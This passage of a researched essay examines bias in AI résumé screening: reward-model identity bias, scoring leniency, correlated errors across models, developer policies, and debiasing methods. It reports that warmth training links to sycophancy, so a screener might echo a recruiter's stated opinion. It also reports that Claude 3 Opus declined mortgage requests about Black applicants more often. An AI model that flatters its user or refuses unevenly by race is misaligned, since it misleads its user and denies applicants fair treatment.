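Other reward models also react to identity. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) tests whether their preferences change when a statement of race or gender is added before an otherwise unchanged answer, and Demir and colleagues cite it as showing that they do. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that reward models match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and can reward harmful stereotypes. Some of this behavior may come from pretraining, since a reward model is usually an adapted language model. *Reward Models Inherit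 Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) makes that claim in its title.

### Whether friendly models give everyone high marks

Alignment training rewards agreeable answers, so it might make models generous. The results of a small test in *You Are Rejected!* (Fu and Shi, 2025) seemed to fit this expectation. Nine models acted as human-resources managers and assessed completed personality questionnaires. No model rejected anyone, and GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat strongly recommended every candidate.

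Larger tests don't show that models generally inflate scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared models with human markers on 977 essays from ENEM, Brazil's university entrance exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B was the only model more lenient than the human markers, scoring essays 30 points higher than they did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower than the humans. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) also found that instruction-trained models tended to be stricter than people.

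Results for academic reviewing were more mixed. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), most models rated conference papers more highly than human reviewers did, and Llama 3.3 70B's scores were 1.50 to 2.43 points higher. GPT-5.4 scored papers about half a point lower than human reviewers at two of the conferences. Leniency therefore seems to depend on the model and the task. These studies didn't compare base models with their fully trained versions, so they can't show how much alignment training contributes to leniency.

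If a model scores everyone too high by the same amount, an employer can correct for this by raising the cut-off. Scores squeezed into a narrow range are harder to correct, because small amounts of noise then decide who passes. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which models avoided the ends of the scale. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that strictness varied with the quality of the essay, so subtracting a fixed number of points wouldn't correct the scores.

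Agreeableness may do more damage when the model agrees with the recruiter, who is the user in screening. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) links training for warmth to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. If a recruiter writes "this one looks promising" before asking for a score, the score may just reflect the recruiter's opinion, although none of these studies tested that.

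### One mistake at ten employers

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of suitable applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given suitable applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model in the same way and make the same mistakes, the chance is 10%.

Both cases average one wrongful rejection per applicant. Independent mistakes spread these rejections out, so about 99% of applicants still have at least seven chances. With shared mistakes, a tenth of the applicants are wrongly rejected ten times each and the rest not at all. Since one offer is enough to get a job, shared mistakes do much more harm.

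Real employers fall somewhere in between. In a simple model, the ten employers share a single judgement for a fraction s of applicants and judge the others independently:

P(all ten wrong) = s × 0.1 + (1 − s) × 0.1¹⁰

If s is one half, every employer wrongly rejects the same 5% or so of suitable applicants. The correlation between any two employers' mistakes is also one half in this model, though other patterns of mistakes with the same correlation can make that percentage lower.

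Using models from different companies doesn't make their mistakes independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often models fail together and simulated firms screening résumés with the same model or different ones. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. According to Bone and colleagues, some applicants in the hiring simulation were rejected by every model.

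*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even closer agreement in forecasting. Across 568 questions about future events, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. These figures overstate how much the models' reasoning has in common, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Bone and colleagues measured shared rejection by counting an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that applicant less than half the time. Post-training raised the share of excluded applicants from 5.6% to 17.3%. If each model had chosen by coin toss, the share would have been about 1%.

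Much of that increase may be legitimate. Each applicant faced one fixed rival, so if all ten models had always agreed on the better candidate, about half of the applicants would have been excluded. Post-training made the models pay more attention to qualifications, and better judges should agree more often. But qualifications can't explain the difference by age, because Bone and colleagues created an older and a younger version of every applicant. The average exclusion rate was 20.1% for the older versions and 14.5% for the younger ones.

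Employers that use the same model with different prompts, cut-offs and job descriptions are somewhat less likely to make the same mistakes. Random variation between runs also helps, although it makes a single employer's scores unreliable. Neither helps much if the model consistently underrates an applicant.

A developer can also fix a fault in a widely used model for thousands of employers at once, whereas improving human hiring means changing one company at a time. This scale makes it more important to get general training right, and more harmful to overlook a group, as developers may have done with disabled applicants.

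### What developers say they intend

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that publishing such rules matters for fairness because people need to understand how AI is treating them and be able to object. A rejected applicant would find it hard to use the published rules to object, since applicants seldom know which model scored them or what the prompt said.

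An earlier version of the Model Spec included the rule "Uphold fairness", according to thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Under this rule, the model should apply the same standards to all groups and reject unjust discrimination. The rule is too general to determine whether a screener should aim for identical treatment, equal error rates or equal selection rates, which often conflict.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, takes a similar approach. It lists fairness among many values for Claude to weigh. It has a firmer rule for users, which is that Claude must not help a business discriminate illegally against them. But when an employer screens résumés, the employer is the user and the applicant is a third party.

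The companies' usage policies, which bind customers rather than models, address high-stakes decisions more directly. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibited customers from automating such decisions in areas including employment, credit and medicine without human review. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 required review by a qualified person and disclosure that AI was involved, but only for services that showed the model's output to consumers. This may not cover an employer that scores résumés internally. Neither policy ensures that the reviewer's judgment is independent of the score.

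Developers' own tests only partly cover the scoring of people. Anthropic staff created the set of 70 decisions that Tamkin and colleagues used, and those decisions are close to this task. The safety tests reported in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions designed to reveal stereotypes. OpenAI's research on "first-person fairness" compares the answers that users with different names receive, so it tests how a model treats its users rather than the people they ask about.

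Good results on such tests may not carry over to other tasks. With one of the training methods Demir and colleagues tried, the model did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests but inserted irrelevant remarks about identity when it wrote freely.

### Who should decide how identity counts

A developer could train every model to ignore race and sex unless the task calls for them. The best argument for this is that the training would also cover recruiters who already paste résumés into ordinary chatbots. Few of them will run an audit or edit a model's activations, so the model's default behavior is the only protection most of their applicants get.

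Demir and colleagues show how such training could work. For each question, the model answers once about a woman (prompt x, answer y) and once about a man (prompt x′, answer y′). A program called τ swaps the gendered words, so that the reward model can score both answers as if they were about the same person. The training then penalises any difference in average reward:

penalty = ½ × (average r(x, y) − average r(x, τ(y′)))² + ½ × (average r(x′, y′) − average r(x′, τ(y)))²

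Because each bracket uses a single prompt, a flat bonus for men or women cancels out. The method kept most of the gain in helpfulness and slowed, but did not stop, the growth of unequal treatment. It also covers only race and sex as the researchers defined them, so it might not help older or disabled applicants.

The opposing view is that developers should keep general models neutral and leave fairness to whoever deploys them. An American employer, a Japanese hospital and a German bank face different laws, and each knows its task better than a model developer does. A built-in racial preference could even create legal trouble for the American employer, since American law forbids treating applicants differently by race, whichever group benefits.

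Developers have no neutral model to offer. The base versions of Gemma 3 and Granite 4 penalised Black names and gave little weight to skills. In Olmo, the training stage that most increased the weight given to qualifications also doubled the penalty for older applicants. Even a developer that adds no deliberate preference will affect the results, so it should at least measure the effect and tell customers about it.

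Training models to abstain, flag limited evidence or refuse some requests is attractive because most errors by the strongest screeners are already abstentions. A model could report that two applicants are too close to separate instead of giving a made-up reason to choose one. But abstaining helps only if a person then reviews the file. Refusals can also be unequal. Claude 3 Opus, for example, answered fewer mortgage requests about Black applicants than about white ones. If a model refused all scoring, employers would probably switch to a less careful competitor.

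Ignoring identity can be a mistake. A 2025 test called Difference Awareness, by Angelina Wang and three colleagues, measures whether models can distinguish cases that require equal treatment from cases where a real difference between groups matters. The clearest examples come from medicine, but employment has some too. American law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for disabled workers, which means taking the disability into account. A model that had learned always to ignore disability would be bad at advising on accommodations.

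A model can learn to ignore identity where it shouldn't affect the answer and still take it into account where it should. Demir and colleagues sorted about 2,500 pairs of prompts into those where identity should change the answer, those where it shouldn't, and those where either response is acceptable. When they applied their penalty only to pairs where identity shouldn't matter, the model's answers remained as good on the pairs where it should.

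The sorting is the contentious part, because somebody has to decide which differences are relevant. Demir and colleagues plan to publish the pairs but withhold the rubrics and dataset splits, to avoid presenting their judgements as the truth. The decision is easier for ordinary screening. A name never shows whether someone can write software or repay a loan, so ignoring it is a reasonable default in those tasks, with exceptions for medicine and accommodation.

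Another option is to keep general models out of these decisions and use tools built and validated for one purpose. Such a tool can learn from real outcomes, and its developer can test it for a particular job. But when Anzenberg and colleagues compared their employer's hiring model with general ones, they measured fairness by counting everyone at or above each model's median score as selected. The result is little evidence of how fair the models would be for an employer that interviews the top 5%.

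Purpose-built tools can also have the problem of shared mistakes, as the clustered rejections at pymetrics suggest. Whether a tool has been validated matters more than whether it was purpose-built, and few vendors have published proof of validation.
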